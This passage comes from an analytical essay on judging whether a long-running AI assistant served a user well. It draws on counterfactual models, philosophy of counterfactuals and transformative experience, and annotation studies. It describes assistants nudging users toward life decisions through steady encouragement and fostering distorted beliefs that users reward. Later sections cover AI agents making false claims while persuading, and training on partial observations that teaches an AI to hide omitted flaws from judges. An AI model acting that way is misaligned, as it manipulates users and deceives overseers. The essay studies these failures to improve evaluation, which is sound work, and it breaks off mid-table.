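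- In January, 50% of nurses like her become restless with the assistant under test and 30% do with the plain one. Mara becomes restless. In the Gumbel-max model, 30 of every 50 nurses who became restless with the assistant would have become restless anyway, so the chance for the other Mara is 60%.
- In spring, the real Mara is choosing between shops. With the plain assistant, 50% of restless nurses and 20% of settled ones move to another ward.
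- In autumn, the real Mara is running her shop. Among nurses with the plain assistant, 80% of those who moved wards are content with nursing, compared with 60% of those who didn't.

The chance that the other Mara moves wards is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%. If we ignored Mara's record and used the 30% from January, it would be 29%. The same calculation for autumn completes the table:

| The other Mara | Using Mara's record | Ignoring it | Difference |
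|---|---|---|---|
| Restless in January | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Moves wards in spring | 38% | 29% | 9 points |
| Content with nursing in autumn | 67.6% | 65.8% | 1.8 points |

By autumn, the developer could replace Mara's whole record with that of a stranger who started the year in the same position, and the prediction would hardly change. Although the developer has a full year of Mara's messages, most of them concern decisions that the other Mara never faced.

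This conclusion assumes that the luck at each step is independent and that the person's situation includes everything lasting about them. If Mara's messages in spring reveal that she has always hated working nights, that is true in both lives and should affect every later prediction. The conclusion also depends on the Gumbel-max model. Perhaps the persistence that got Mara a good lease would have got her a good ward too. Another causal model could include that link, but the developer couldn't confirm it by comparing groups of nurses, just as a trial couldn't settle the coin example.

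Kazemi and colleagues address this by considering only alternative paths that come back within reach of the real one at least once every k steps. This can exclude the alternatives that matter most. In one of their tests, an agent crossing a grid fell into a trap. When k was 6 or less, every alternative that met the rule also led to the trap, and the agent could reach its goal only when k was 7 or more. For Mara, a small k would allow only other lives in which she is still close to opening a shop, while a larger k would allow the life in which she never considers it, where her record is least informative.

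### A good account of the real year proves little

A developer can't validate a simulator just by checking that it reproduces the year Mara actually had. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) show why in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*. They simulated two *chaotic* systems, in which tiny differences grow until the outcomes are unrelated, and one system of growth that levels off. They estimated each system's hidden state and settings from noisy observations, then asked what would have happened from a slightly different starting point. For the chaotic systems, the change was 0.0001 in one variable.

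The researchers accurately reconstructed what really happened, but their counterfactuals for the chaotic systems were inaccurate. In one of these, the Lorenz system, predictions departed from the reference path after about 500 steps with the true settings, about 300 with the researchers' best estimates of them, and about 10 when they allowed for the full uncertainty in those estimates. In the system that levels off, the errors stayed acceptable.

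The predictions included random disturbances that the reference path left out, so part of the gap comes from that mismatch. But the researchers also knew the exact form of the equations, and nobody has equations for a nurse's life. The developer also can't be sure whether Mara's year was chaotic, because, as Aalaila and colleagues note, it is hard to tell a chaotic system from a merely complicated one using noisy data.

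Chaos alone doesn't rule out an answer. A chaotic system can be deterministic, so that each exact starting point leads to only one future. But "if Mara had used the plain assistant" doesn't specify an exact starting point. It leaves open what she typed on the first evening and how long she stayed up reading the reply. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington makes this point about coins. Even if physics fixes how every toss lands, supposing that you had tossed a coin doesn't fix how you would have tossed it. If details that small could change whether Mara leaves nursing, determinism doesn't give the developer's question a single answer.

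### What would make the answer true?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys several accounts of counterfactuals, including causal models. The best-known accounts use *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have been. *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2025) explains and criticizes these accounts.

In Stalnaker's original account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the possible world that is most like ours among those where A happens. David Lewis objected that several worlds can be equally close to ours. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer to the actual world. Lewis's account requires C to happen in all the closest worlds. He also allowed for cases where no world is closest because there is always a closer one. Stalnaker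 later treated each way of breaking a tie as acceptable and called the counterfactual indeterminate if its truth depends on which one is used.

Suppose that the closest worlds in which Mara used the plain assistant are tied, and that she decides to leave nursing in half of them. The accounts then disagree about the sentence "She would have decided to leave":

| Account | "She would have decided to leave" |
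|---|---|
| Stalnaker's original account | True or false, depending on which single world is closest |
| Stalnaker's later account | Indeterminate |
| Lewis | False, and so is "She would have decided to stay" |
| Hájek | False, but "There is a 50% chance that she would have" can be true |

Similarity can also give the wrong result when there is no tie. In the real world Mara ends up in a shop, so on a crude measure the most similar world without the assistant is one where something else leads her to the same shop. That measure would imply that the assistant made no difference. Lewis later gave more exact rules about which similarities count. Hájek thinks no such repair will work, because any account based only on the closest worlds leaves out others that had a real chance of happening.

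Hájek himself thinks the counterfactual is true only if the chance of C given A was 1 when the two histories forked. Since almost everything involves some chance, he concludes that most of the counterfactuals people assert are false. Even a dropped cup might not have fallen, because someone could have caught it.

Hájek argues that even a very high chance of an outcome doesn't make it true that the outcome would have happened. His example is a coin with a 0.999999 chance of landing heads. If that chance is high enough, then each of 100 million imaginary tosses would land heads, so all of them would. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same rule the coin would not land heads every time. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because someone can always imagine more tosses. Hájek accepts that people can reasonably go on saying that the cup would have fallen,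 since this is close enough to true. "He would have been happy with that dinner" may also be close enough. But if Mara's chance of leaving was 50%, neither "she would have left" nor "she would have stayed" is close to true.

Other philosophers resist this conclusion. In *Chances and Conditionals*, Mellor (2018) argues that chances don't make counterfactuals false, because hidden variables might still settle the outcome. In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) suggests that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which nothing else explains. The untossed coin would then have a definite result, just like the stolen one. Hájek rejects such facts in *Contra counterfactism*, and elsewhere objects that they are mysterious and that we would need an enormous number of them. Another reply, from a discussion on the blog post *Kocurek on chance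 and would*, is that "the coin could have landed tails" and "it would not have landed tails" can both be true, though they can't both be certain.

The hidden coin U in the earlier example is much like the facts that Stefánsson proposes. A structural causal model assumes that something about Mara already settles how she would have responded in a life she never lived. If Hájek is right, that assumption is often false, and the answer from Pearl's third step then describes only the model, not a fact about her. If Stefánsson is right, the fact exists, but he agrees that nobody can observe it. Either way, a developer can't base a reward on it, so the dispute matters less to developers than to philosophers. The developer can only hope to estimate the chance that Mara would have responded in a given way.

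### Questions the other Mara never asks

There can't even be a probability that Mara would have reached a given answer unless the question makes sense in both lives. "Was leaving right?" makes sense to a woman who has left. In the other year, Mara might have joined a ward with different colleagues and spent her evenings deciding whether to train as a midwife. She would then have reached no conclusion about whether leaving was right, because the question would never have come up.

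Suppose the developer runs 100 rollouts of the other year. In 20 of them Mara concludes that she should leave nursing, in 30 she considers it and decides to stay, and in 50 the question never arises. The developer could report any of these figures:

- Counting the 50 as not having decided to leave, 20% of the Maras reach the assistant's conclusion.
- Leaving them out, the figure is 40%. But the Maras who considered leaving were probably unhappier than the rest, so this gives the unhappy ones more say.
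- The developer could put the question to the 50 in December. If 15 said they should leave, the total would be 35%.

The last option includes 15 answers from a life in which someone asked Mara whether she should leave nursing. Those answers make it look the most complete, but the developer set out to simulate a different life. The wording of the question could also change the number. Even with a perfect simulator, the developer would still have to choose which figure to use, and that requires deciding what silence means before simulating anything.

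The assistant can also make this problem worse by raising new questions, which may be one of its most powerful kinds of influence. If it had only answered questions Mara was already asking, the other Mara would usually have an answer to compare. She is less likely to have one for a question the assistant introduced, which makes the assistant harder to judge.

### Chances, limits and shared questions

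Some claims about the other life are still usable, such as a probability based on what everyone knew when the lives diverged: "given her situation in January, there was a 66% chance that she would have been content with nursing by autumn". On Hájek's account, such statements can be true. The developer can also check them in groups, by seeing whether about 66% of similar nurses who used the plain assistant were content.

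Another is a range that holds whichever causal model is correct. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, give formulas for such ranges. Nurses have to renew their licenses whether or not they are thinking of leaving, so suppose Mara's renewal comes up in October, and she renews. Let a be the share of similar nurses who renew with the assistant under test, and b the share who renew with the plain one. With no further assumptions, the chance that she would have renewed anyway is at least (a + b − 1) ÷ a and at most b ÷ a, within the limits of 0 and 1:

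| Renew with the assistant (a) | Renew with the plain one (b) | Chance she would have renewed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0–100% |
| 90% | 60% | 56–67% |
| 90% | 90% | 89–100% |

The first row is the coin example again, and its range excludes nothing. The range in the last row is narrow enough to be nearly an answer. Ranges are narrow when people in similar situations mostly do the same thing, and they widen as people split more evenly. They also widen over a chain of events. If a conclusion depends on twelve steps in a row, each with a range of 89–100%, the range for all twelve is about 24–100%.

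More data helps only up to a point. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculated how well a better plan would have done in a simulated grid where the agent's moves sometimes go wrong. With 10,000 recorded runs, the average range for the plan's score was 183 to 398. With a million runs, it was 241 to 389. Even with perfect knowledge of every probability, the range would still be 249 to 387, because different causal models fit the same probabilities. Assuming a single model hides this uncertainty. Plans based on one such model, the Gumbel-max model, did worse in the worst case than plans that allowed for every compatible model. In one environment, their average worst-case score was −4.8, compared with 34.6 for the plans that allowed for every compatible model.

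Another advantage of the license renewal is that both Maras have to decide about it. Other questions have the same answer in both lives, such as whether the assistant told her the correct rent for the shop and how many months her savings in January would have covered. If she asked the assistant at the start never to let her spend her last six months of savings, anyone can check whether it respected that. The developer can choose such questions in January, before the two lives diverge. Checking the answers would expose an assistant that misquoted the rent, but not one that gave Mara accurate figures every week until she stopped wanting to be a nurse.

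## Can a person judge a life they have not lived?

Suppose the developer could consult the uninfluenced Mara in December, when she has spent the year with the plain assistant and is still a nurse. The developer tells her about the other Mara, who left the ward and now runs a shop, and asks whether that life is better for her than the one she has. Even though nobody has to simulate her answer and she gives it honestly, she may not know enough to judge. Derek, the would-be poet, had the same problem.

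### What only the shopkeeper has learned

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula gives someone a few moments to decide whether to become a vampire. All the vampires this person has met recommend it, including a friend who had doubts beforehand, but the friend says that only a vampire can understand what is good about it. The vampires' enthusiasm is hard to interpret because the bite may have changed what they want.

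Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person what something is like, which they couldn't have learned from a description, and also changes what they care about most. Paul compares learning what something is like to seeing a color. Nobody can describe the sky to a person who has never seen color, and being in love or raising a child may be just as hard to describe. People who have had such an experience can also accurately imagine related situations, which they couldn't do before. Paul's everyday examples include having a child, emigrating, joining the military and becoming a lawyer.

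The usual way to make a decision is to give each outcome a value, multiply it by its probability and add up the results. If Mara can't imagine the shopkeeper's life well enough to value it, she can't do this calculation, however accurate her probabilities are.

Mara could have trouble comparing the two lives even with all the numbers. Suppose Mara the nurse and Mara the shopkeeper agree that nursing scores 8 for security and 2 for independence, while the shop scores 3 and 9. The nurse counts security three times as heavily as independence. After a year in the shop, the shopkeeper counts independence three times as heavily as security, so each ranks her own work higher.

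| Who is judging | Nursing | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse (security × 3) | 26 | 18 |
| The shopkeeper (independence × 3) | 14 | 30 |

They agree on every fact in the table, and each prefers her own life. The nurse might know in advance that a year in a shop would reverse her ranking, but she still couldn't tell whether the year would teach her how much independence matters or just get her used to being short of money.

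### Big decisions and small steps

Before Paul, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that some decisions are too big for the standard theory of rational choice. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares that theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or outer space. The theory takes a person's beliefs and desires as given and works out what they should do, which is fine for choosing a restaurant. But a big decision changes those beliefs and desires, and often can't be undone.

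Her earlier paper *Opting* contrasts making such a decision deliberately with converting and drifting. Mara's year looks more like drifting. She asked what shops cost, then visited one, then priced a lease, and each step taught her something about the next. By November she had only a small step left. The uninfluenced Mara has to judge the whole change at once, and that change gets larger as the interaction gets longer.

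### Learning about a life secondhand

Many philosophers think that Paul exaggerates how little we can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their arguments. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some idea of what being a parent is like. Others suggest starting from familiar parts of the experience, such as being short of sleep and money, or imagining a scaled-up version of babysitting. Similarly, Mara knows what long days on her feet are like, and may have worked in a shop as a student.

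Paul replies that if someone's past has already taught them enough, the experience isn't transformative for them. This is fair as a definition, but it means that nobody can tell whether Mara can judge opening a shop without knowing her past. A nurse who grew up above her parents' bakery might be an excellent judge.

Another reply is that Mara can know how good something is without knowing what it is like. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, 2015) describes a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems reasonable to look. Similarly, if nearly every nurse who opened a shop were glad they did, Mara could conclude that she would probably be glad too.

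But Mara would have to be sure that she resembles those nurses. Suppose 80% of nurses who opened shops are glad they did, but most of them had wanted a shop for years. Among the few who hadn't considered it until someone suggested it, only 30% are glad. If Mara can't tell which group she is in, she can't use either figure. The philosopher Sarah Moss makes this argument about childbirth and parenthood, where people may not know which of their traits make them exceptions.

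Paul also objects that someone who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing authentically, by values they have set for themselves. This matters less to a developer, who needs an accurate score from Mara rather than an authentic choice. But a developer who wanted only a summary of former nurses' reports could read them without asking her. The developer asks the uninfluenced Mara to find out what she herself would make of the shop, and she has to guess that.

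### An adviser who knows everything

Philosophers have tried to define what is good for a person by describing a judge without these gaps. What is good for someone can't just be whatever they desire, because they might want to drink a glass of bleach that they think is water. One proposal is that it is whatever they would desire if they knew all the facts. But a post on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the user crazy88, gives a case where this fails too. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them wouldn't want to, because they would already know.

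In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by asking the informed self for advice. He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, along with all the facts about themselves and their circumstances. He calls the result A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were about to be in A's position. For example, a traveler, Lonnie, feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. For Railton, the facts about Lonnie make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts.

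A developer might therefore hope to consult Mara-Plus, who has never spoken to the assistant but knows everything about both lives. But Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that even someone choosing between two films needs to know how each would affect them, and that only someone who has seen the films can know this. By this reasoning, Mara-Plus would need to have lived every life open to Mara.

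Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that this can't work. Suppose that we can assess some lives only by living them, and that living one can make us unable to experience another without bias. If Mara-Plus lives the lives one after another, she enters the shop with the memories and habits of a nurse, so her year there differs from that of someone who had never nursed. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and gets all her memories back at the end, remembering the shop as someone who has also lived fifty other lives may be very different from being happy in it at the time. Sobel adds that the process might drive her insane, or that she might find any ordinary life so limited compared with her own that she would advise Mara to die.

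Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Each life takes a certain character to appreciate, so a person choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of stubborn insensitivity would have to become a different person to appreciate each one. Comparing licorice and peach ice cream requires no such change. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin notes that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible. The objection also doesn't apply to theories that require only what the person is capable of knowing, rather than all there is to know.

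In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern collects replies to both critics. One, from a 2006 thesis by Stephen Campbell, is to compare lives two at a time, with a points system to settle ties and circular results. Ten possible lives would need 45 comparisons, and the ranking would be approximate, like a ranking of ice cream flavors. This makes the task smaller, but each comparison still needs one Mara who remembers both lives. Gerald Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) also defends the informed adviser. According to Gwern, Beaulieu thinks a good enough memory would let her appreciate conflicting points of view. Anton Tupa denies that she has to take up a life's point of view at all, and thinks facts about the life would be enough.

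The LessWrong post suggests replacing the single adviser with a parliament of versions of the same person who had developed along different paths. They would vote and make trades, and no one would have to forget anything. But, as the post acknowledges, a member who had only ever been a nurse could still misjudge the shop. In Mara's case, another member would be the shopkeeper, whose enthusiasm the developer wanted to check.

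These replies are more convincing if the judge only has to be roughly right. Gwern observes that Sobel's argument depends on a judge who must never make a mistake. The LessWrong post similarly distinguishes a definition of what is good for someone, which has to be right in every case, from a method of finding out, which can sometimes be wrong. A developer needs only a method, and a judge who was wrong about a few unusual lives would still be far better than a thumbs-up rating.

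### The order in which she learns

Railton saw another possible weakness, which is harder for a developer to accept. We can often predict how someone's desires would change if they learned one new fact, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. Railton suggests that we could get from A to A+ through a long series of such small changes. This assumes that the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, which he admits is a "big 'if'".

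The order of Mara's experiences can affect what she ends up wanting, because each one can change how she responds to the next. Order doesn't matter when she adds up costs. If she has $30,000 in savings, and a year in a shop would cost her $12,000 in rent and $6,000 in stock, she would have $12,000 left whichever bill she read first. But suppose her wish for a shop is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a good month in a shop moves it halfway to 1, and a good month on a well-run ward moves it halfway to 0. If the shop comes first, her wish rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, which is lower than where it started. If the ward comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, which is higher than where it started.

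Real people don't follow such a neat rule, and sometimes the first experience has more effect than the last. But if order matters at all, "Mara with full information" could describe many versions of her who disagree with each other. Ten experiences can come in more than 3.6 million orders. The developer could try a sample of these orders and trust only the verdicts that nearly all the resulting Maras share. The Maras might agree that Mara shouldn't spend her last savings but disagree about the shop.

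Letting Mara choose the order doesn't settle which order is best either, because she might choose differently after a good shift than after a bad one. Asking the informed Mara is circular, because she will tend to approve of the order that gave her the values she has. The assistant's 300 conversations also taught her about nursing and shops in a particular order. If everything it told her was true, the shopkeeper and an informed Mara might differ mainly in who chose the order.

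### A directive written before dementia

People judge a life they haven't lived yet when they write an *advance directive*, a document that sets out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. People often write one with dementia in mind.

In 1991 Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease called Margo. She spent her time reading, painting and eating peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, years earlier, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. He argued that her earlier wishes should still govern her care. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). Much of their dispute is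 about whether the earlier or the later Margo's wishes have authority, but each side also depends on a claim about what each Margo knows.

Dworkin argues that people care about how their days feel but also have convictions about what would make their life as a whole good. Judging that requires a view of the whole life. The earlier Margo had such a view, but the later Margo, though she can enjoy her sandwich, can no longer ask how these years fit with the rest of her life.

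Dresser replied that people who write directives may know very little about what living with dementia is like. They may imagine it as worse than it turns out to be, and by the time they could find out, they can no longer revise the document. Firlik's description suggests how large such a mistake could be, though he too was only an observer.

Both seem right about knowledge. The earlier Margo knows what she wanted her life to amount to, the later one knows what the days are like, and neither can learn what the other knows. Sobel and Rosati describe a similar situation, but theirs involves an imaginary superhuman adviser.

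Mara's case is easier than Margo's in one respect, because the shopkeeper remembers nursing and can compare her two lives in a way the later Margo can't. If experience were all that mattered, the shopkeeper would be a better judge than the uninfluenced Mara. The developer distrusts her only because the assistant had a year to influence how she interpreted that experience.

### Informing the judge without persuading her

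The uninfluenced Mara therefore can't judge the shopkeeper's life without more information, and some of that information could turn her into the shopkeeper. Railton mentions a version of this problem in a footnote. Giving someone the knowledge they need may change the interests we are trying to measure, just as asking about a preference in a survey can change it. He thinks we need a theory of how the measurement disturbs the result, but he doesn't think we should give up.

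Even a small disturbance matters here, though it wouldn't for most purposes, because it could be the same influence that the developer wanted to exclude. If Mara reads all 3,000 messages to find out how the other Mara came to love her shop, she also reads a year of encouragement to leave nursing, as would any stranger who judged the transcript. If she instead lives through the same year with the same assistant, she is no longer uninfluenced.

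The nurse can also expect to change her mind without knowing whether the change would be an improvement. Parfit described a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. His prediction about his later opinions may be accurate, but he treats the change as a loss, while the rich man he becomes might say that he had grown wiser. If the developer tells the nurse that a year in the shop would win her over, she could see that change as a loss or as a sign that she would have grown wiser.

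Often, though, plain facts are enough. Lonnie doesn't have to live through a week of dehydration to agree that he should drink water, because he already wants to feel better and knows what that is like. Mara doesn't have to run a shop to answer questions that both her lives share, such as whether the assistant misquoted the rent. Facts can also be enough when a person's current life is very bad. Rachel McKinnon argues that for some trans people the alternative to transitioning is so terrible that transitioning can be rational even if they don't know what life afterwards will be like. Similarly, if another year on the ward would have wrecked Mara's health, she could approve of leaving without knowing much about what running a shop is like.

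A person has the most trouble judging a life she has not lived when both it and her current life are tolerable and the choice depends on how the new one would feel to live, especially if living it would change the standards she judges it by. That describes Mara's year fairly well, and probably many of the career and relationship decisions that people bring to an assistant.

Even then, she could learn about the shop without learning about it from the assistant. The developer could arrange for her to work in a shop for a month, with only the plain assistant to talk to. The month might change her, and she couldn't be sure whether she had learned something or had just come to like the shop through familiarity. But the assistant under test would have had no part in it, so it couldn't earn a better score by influencing her. If she hated the month, the shopkeeper's delight would look more suspicious,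 although a month in someone else's shop is different from a year in one's own.

The real Mara could do this in January, before her first conversation with the assistant, and the developer could record what she thought. The uninfluenced judge would then have some experience of both lives. But somebody would have to know in January which lives to try. There are few candidates when the interaction lasts one evening, but over a year the assistant might lead her toward emigrating, having a child or joining a religious order. She also couldn't try being a mother for a month.

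## Can outsiders judge a long interaction from its record?

A held-out evaluator has one clear advantage over the uninfluenced Mara: the developer can hire one and doesn't have to simulate anything. Suppose the developer gives the record of Mara's year to a stranger who has never used the assistant and asks whether the assistant served her well. The stranger has only the record to go on.

### What the record leaves out

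In March, Mara writes that she could probably manage the rent on a small shop, and the assistant replies that this sounds realistic. The stranger can't tell whether that was a good reply. Mara never mentioned how much she has saved, or that she once ran a market stall that lost money. She may have been cheerful or exhausted when she wrote "probably", and she may have wanted encouragement or wanted to be talked out of it. Two days earlier her manager had refused her a transfer, but she told only her sister, not the assistant. The record also doesn't show whether she then called the landlord or forgot about the shop.

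Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm in Claude conversations rather than harm itself, because users' values and later actions rarely appear in a chat. In about one conversation in 2,000, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and they consider this a lower bound. Someone who follows bad advice and regrets it may never come back to say so.

Missing context can also reverse a verdict. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a judge scored real users' health conversations from four countries in the Global South, first without each user's accumulated profile and then with it. Four conversations described in the paper fell from the top safety score to the bottom when the profile was added. Some replies gave generic advice that was unsafe for that user, and others sounded supportive but went to people whose profiles recorded an acute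 mental health problem. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) defines safe advice as dependent on a person's "specific circumstances and vulnerabilities".

In these health conversations, nobody could check the scores against what happened to the user. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do computer tasks for simulated users, allows this check because each task either succeeded or failed. Two people rated 990 results from the user's dialogue and the agent's final answer, without seeing the original task. The simulated user had full information about the user's need, and its ratings separated successes from failures better than the two people's ratings did.

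A judge who lacks context could at least decline to answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' chats with AI, instructs annotators to label only whether the user seemed satisfied, because judging the output is too hard without knowing what the user intended. Annotators who can't decide within about three minutes choose "Cannot Judge". Mara's judge should have that option too, but a judge who chose it for most of the year wouldn't help the developer.

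### Thirty hours of reading

If Mara's 3,000 messages average 150 words each, the record is 450,000 words long and takes 30 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Five readers would need 150 hours in total. At $12 an hour, the rate annotators earned in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), that costs $1,800 for one user, and the developer may have millions of users.

A judge who reads only a sample to save time can easily miss the conversations that mattered most. Suppose three of the 300 conversations were decisive, including the one in which the assistant talked Mara out of a second transfer request. If the judge reads 15 at random, the chance of missing all three is 285/300 × 284/299 × 283/298, or 86%. The judge would have to read 161 conversations for a 90% chance of seeing at least one of the three, and 290 for a 90% chance of seeing them all.

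Sampling doesn't work much better if the influence is spread evenly. Suppose the assistant adds 0.1 points to Mara's wish to leave in every conversation, and a reader's guess about each conversation's effect is typically off by 1 point in either direction. The average guess over 15 conversations is typically off by about 0.26 points, which is too much to detect a 0.1-point effect. Over all 300, it is off by about 0.06 points, so the effect would be just barely detectable.

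A filter could choose the conversations instead. The screening model that Sharma and colleagues used kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe warning signs. If a filter caught each of Mara's three decisive conversations 90% of the time, independently, it would nearly always catch at least one and would catch all three 73% of the time, which is far better than random sampling. But the filter checks one conversation at a time for signs that its designers thought of, so it would probably pass an assistant that never wrote anything alarming but mentioned a happy shopkeeper every two weeks.

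### Outsiders agree with each other more than with the user

Short conversations show how well outsiders judge when they can read the whole record. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) studied a voice assistant that guided Alexa users through recipes and household repairs. Some users rated their conversation from 1 to 5 at the end. The researchers picked 20 conversations at each rating level and had three annotators rate the transcripts from the user's point of view.

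After the researchers grouped the ratings into negative (1–2) and positive (3–5), the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time but with the users only 61%. *Kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.59 among the annotators and 0.22 between annotators and users.

Hiring more outsiders would not fix this problem, because pooling their judgments cancels out individual quirks but leaves whatever they all fail to see. Ferreira and colleagues think that outsiders apply stricter standards, since their average rating was 2.7 and the users' was 3.4. But the sample had 20 conversations at each rating level, which makes the users' average for it 3.0, so the real difference in strictness is probably nearer 0.3.

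Outsiders can do much better than this. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used 800 pairs of replies from a Chinese AI assistant's logs, where a user had either picked one of two replies or asked for a new one. Ten annotators, who knew nothing about the users beyond the dialogue, identified the preferred reply 82.7% of the time. People had checked all the pairs before they were included, which may partly explain the high accuracy. The researchers also assumed that anyone who asked for a new reply preferred it to the old one. But the main reason is probably that comparing two replies is easier than rating one, and Mara's judge has only one year to rate, with no alternative to compare it with.

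Outside readers also find it easier to recognize what an assistant did than what the person wanted. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people held 200 conversations with language models and labeled, turn by turn, how the model had behaved and how they would have liked it to behave. Eleven language models then predicted these labels from the conversations. All of them predicted actual behavior (83–86% correct) better than preferred behavior (77–83%). The models also had to rank three versions of each reply as the participant would. The best model ordered 65% of the pairs correctly, and five models did slightly worse than chance. Human outsiders might do better, though they would be working from the same text.

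A judge might be able to spot manipulation without knowing what Mara wanted, but checking for false claims wouldn't be enough, because an assistant can wear someone down without saying anything false. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to persuade, deceive or coerce other AI agents, and used an automatic scorer to look for false claims in the transcripts, meaning claims that contradicted the documents for that setting. The persuasion instructions forbade making things up, but 57% of the persuasion transcripts from three settings where an agent sought approval still contained a false claim. Mara's judge would have no such documents about her life to check the assistant's claims against.

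People can agree fairly well about which persuasion strategies a text contains. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two members of the research team labeled the strategies in 100 items and reached a kappa of 0.66. But naming a strategy is easier than judging its use. Two readers could agree that the assistant used a happy shopkeeper as an example and still disagree about whether it manipulated Mara.

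Judges can disagree even when they are careful and well informed. In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that a panel of experts was unanimous on only half of the replies it rated for how human they seemed. The experts differed over what the user was feeling and whether to offer advice at all. One might find a short reply cold while another thought it suitably restrained. Lin and colleagues treat these differences as legitimate and require only that an automated judge stay within the range of reasonable opinion. A developer who did the same for Mara would have no single score to train on.

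Pooling also works better for some questions than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, about five raters per conversation gave a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.47 for rapport. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, rapport would need about 13 raters to reach 0.69, and reading Mara's year would take them 390 hours in total. The raters also answered 18 questions about each conversation, and many of their answers largely reflected a single overall impression. If the developer asks the stranger separately about honesty, pressure and usefulness, the three answers may mostly reflect whether the stranger liked the assistant.

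Outsiders' judgments are more dependable when averaged across many conversations. People who compared 22 debaters for *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) agreed only weakly about who was more persuasive in a given case (0.188 on a kappa-like scale), yet the overall ranking was highly stable. So strangers might be able to tell a developer which of two assistants seems pushier in general, even if they can't judge what either did to Mara.

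### When users approve and outsiders object

In the data from Sharma and colleagues, the outsider was an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, and users gave more thumbs-up than average to the conversations it flagged. The assistant had probably fooled some of these users, since they took up elaborate conspiracy theories and thanked it for opening their eyes. But the ratings can't show that Opus 4.5's flags were right in general.

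The classifier flagged risks, so a conversation could get a "moderate" rating because the user regularly asked what to do about significant decisions. Some of those users may have already decided and wanted help with the wording. The paper acknowledges that deferring to someone isn't always harmful, and that users' high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer. Each user rated a whole conversation with a single click, which may have been a response to something else in it. The classifier and the user could both be right if a conversation was risky but didn't harm that user.

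When the researchers compared the classifier's ratings with human labels, over 95% were within one level of the human's. But there were only four levels, from "none" to "severe", so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". Even a stricter test wouldn't show whether outsiders can judge an interaction from its record, because the human labelers were outsiders too. They could confirm that the classifier rated conversations as they did, but they had no more information about the users' lives than it had.

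Users did agree with the classifier about one group, giving low approval to conversations where it found that people had acted against their own values. But the classifier often identified these cases by the regret that users expressed in the chat, so the agreement partly results from its method. To find out whether the users or the classifier were right in the other cases, researchers would need to follow users for months and see what happened to them. Even then, a user who still held a false belief would report being satisfied.

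### Rewarding what looks good

An assistant that trains on a stranger's scores can learn to exploit what strangers can't see, even if it has no information about any particular one. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, something happens (s), and the judge sees only an observation of it (o). The judge forms a belief B(s | o), the probability of each thing that might have happened given what they saw, and scores the average value of these possibilities:

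Judge's score for o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here G(s) is the true value of what happened, and the sum covers all possibilities. If the developer trains on these scores as if the judge had seen everything, the AI learns to make its conduct look as good as possible.

Suppose Mara asks the assistant to check a lease for traps, and the judge sees its answer but not the lease. If the answer is a short "this looks fine", the judge can't tell whether the lease was sound or the assistant left out a trap. The table shows the scores from a trusting judge, who thinks there is a 15% chance that it left one out, and from a suspicious judge, who thinks the chance is 30%:

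| What the assistant did | True value | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
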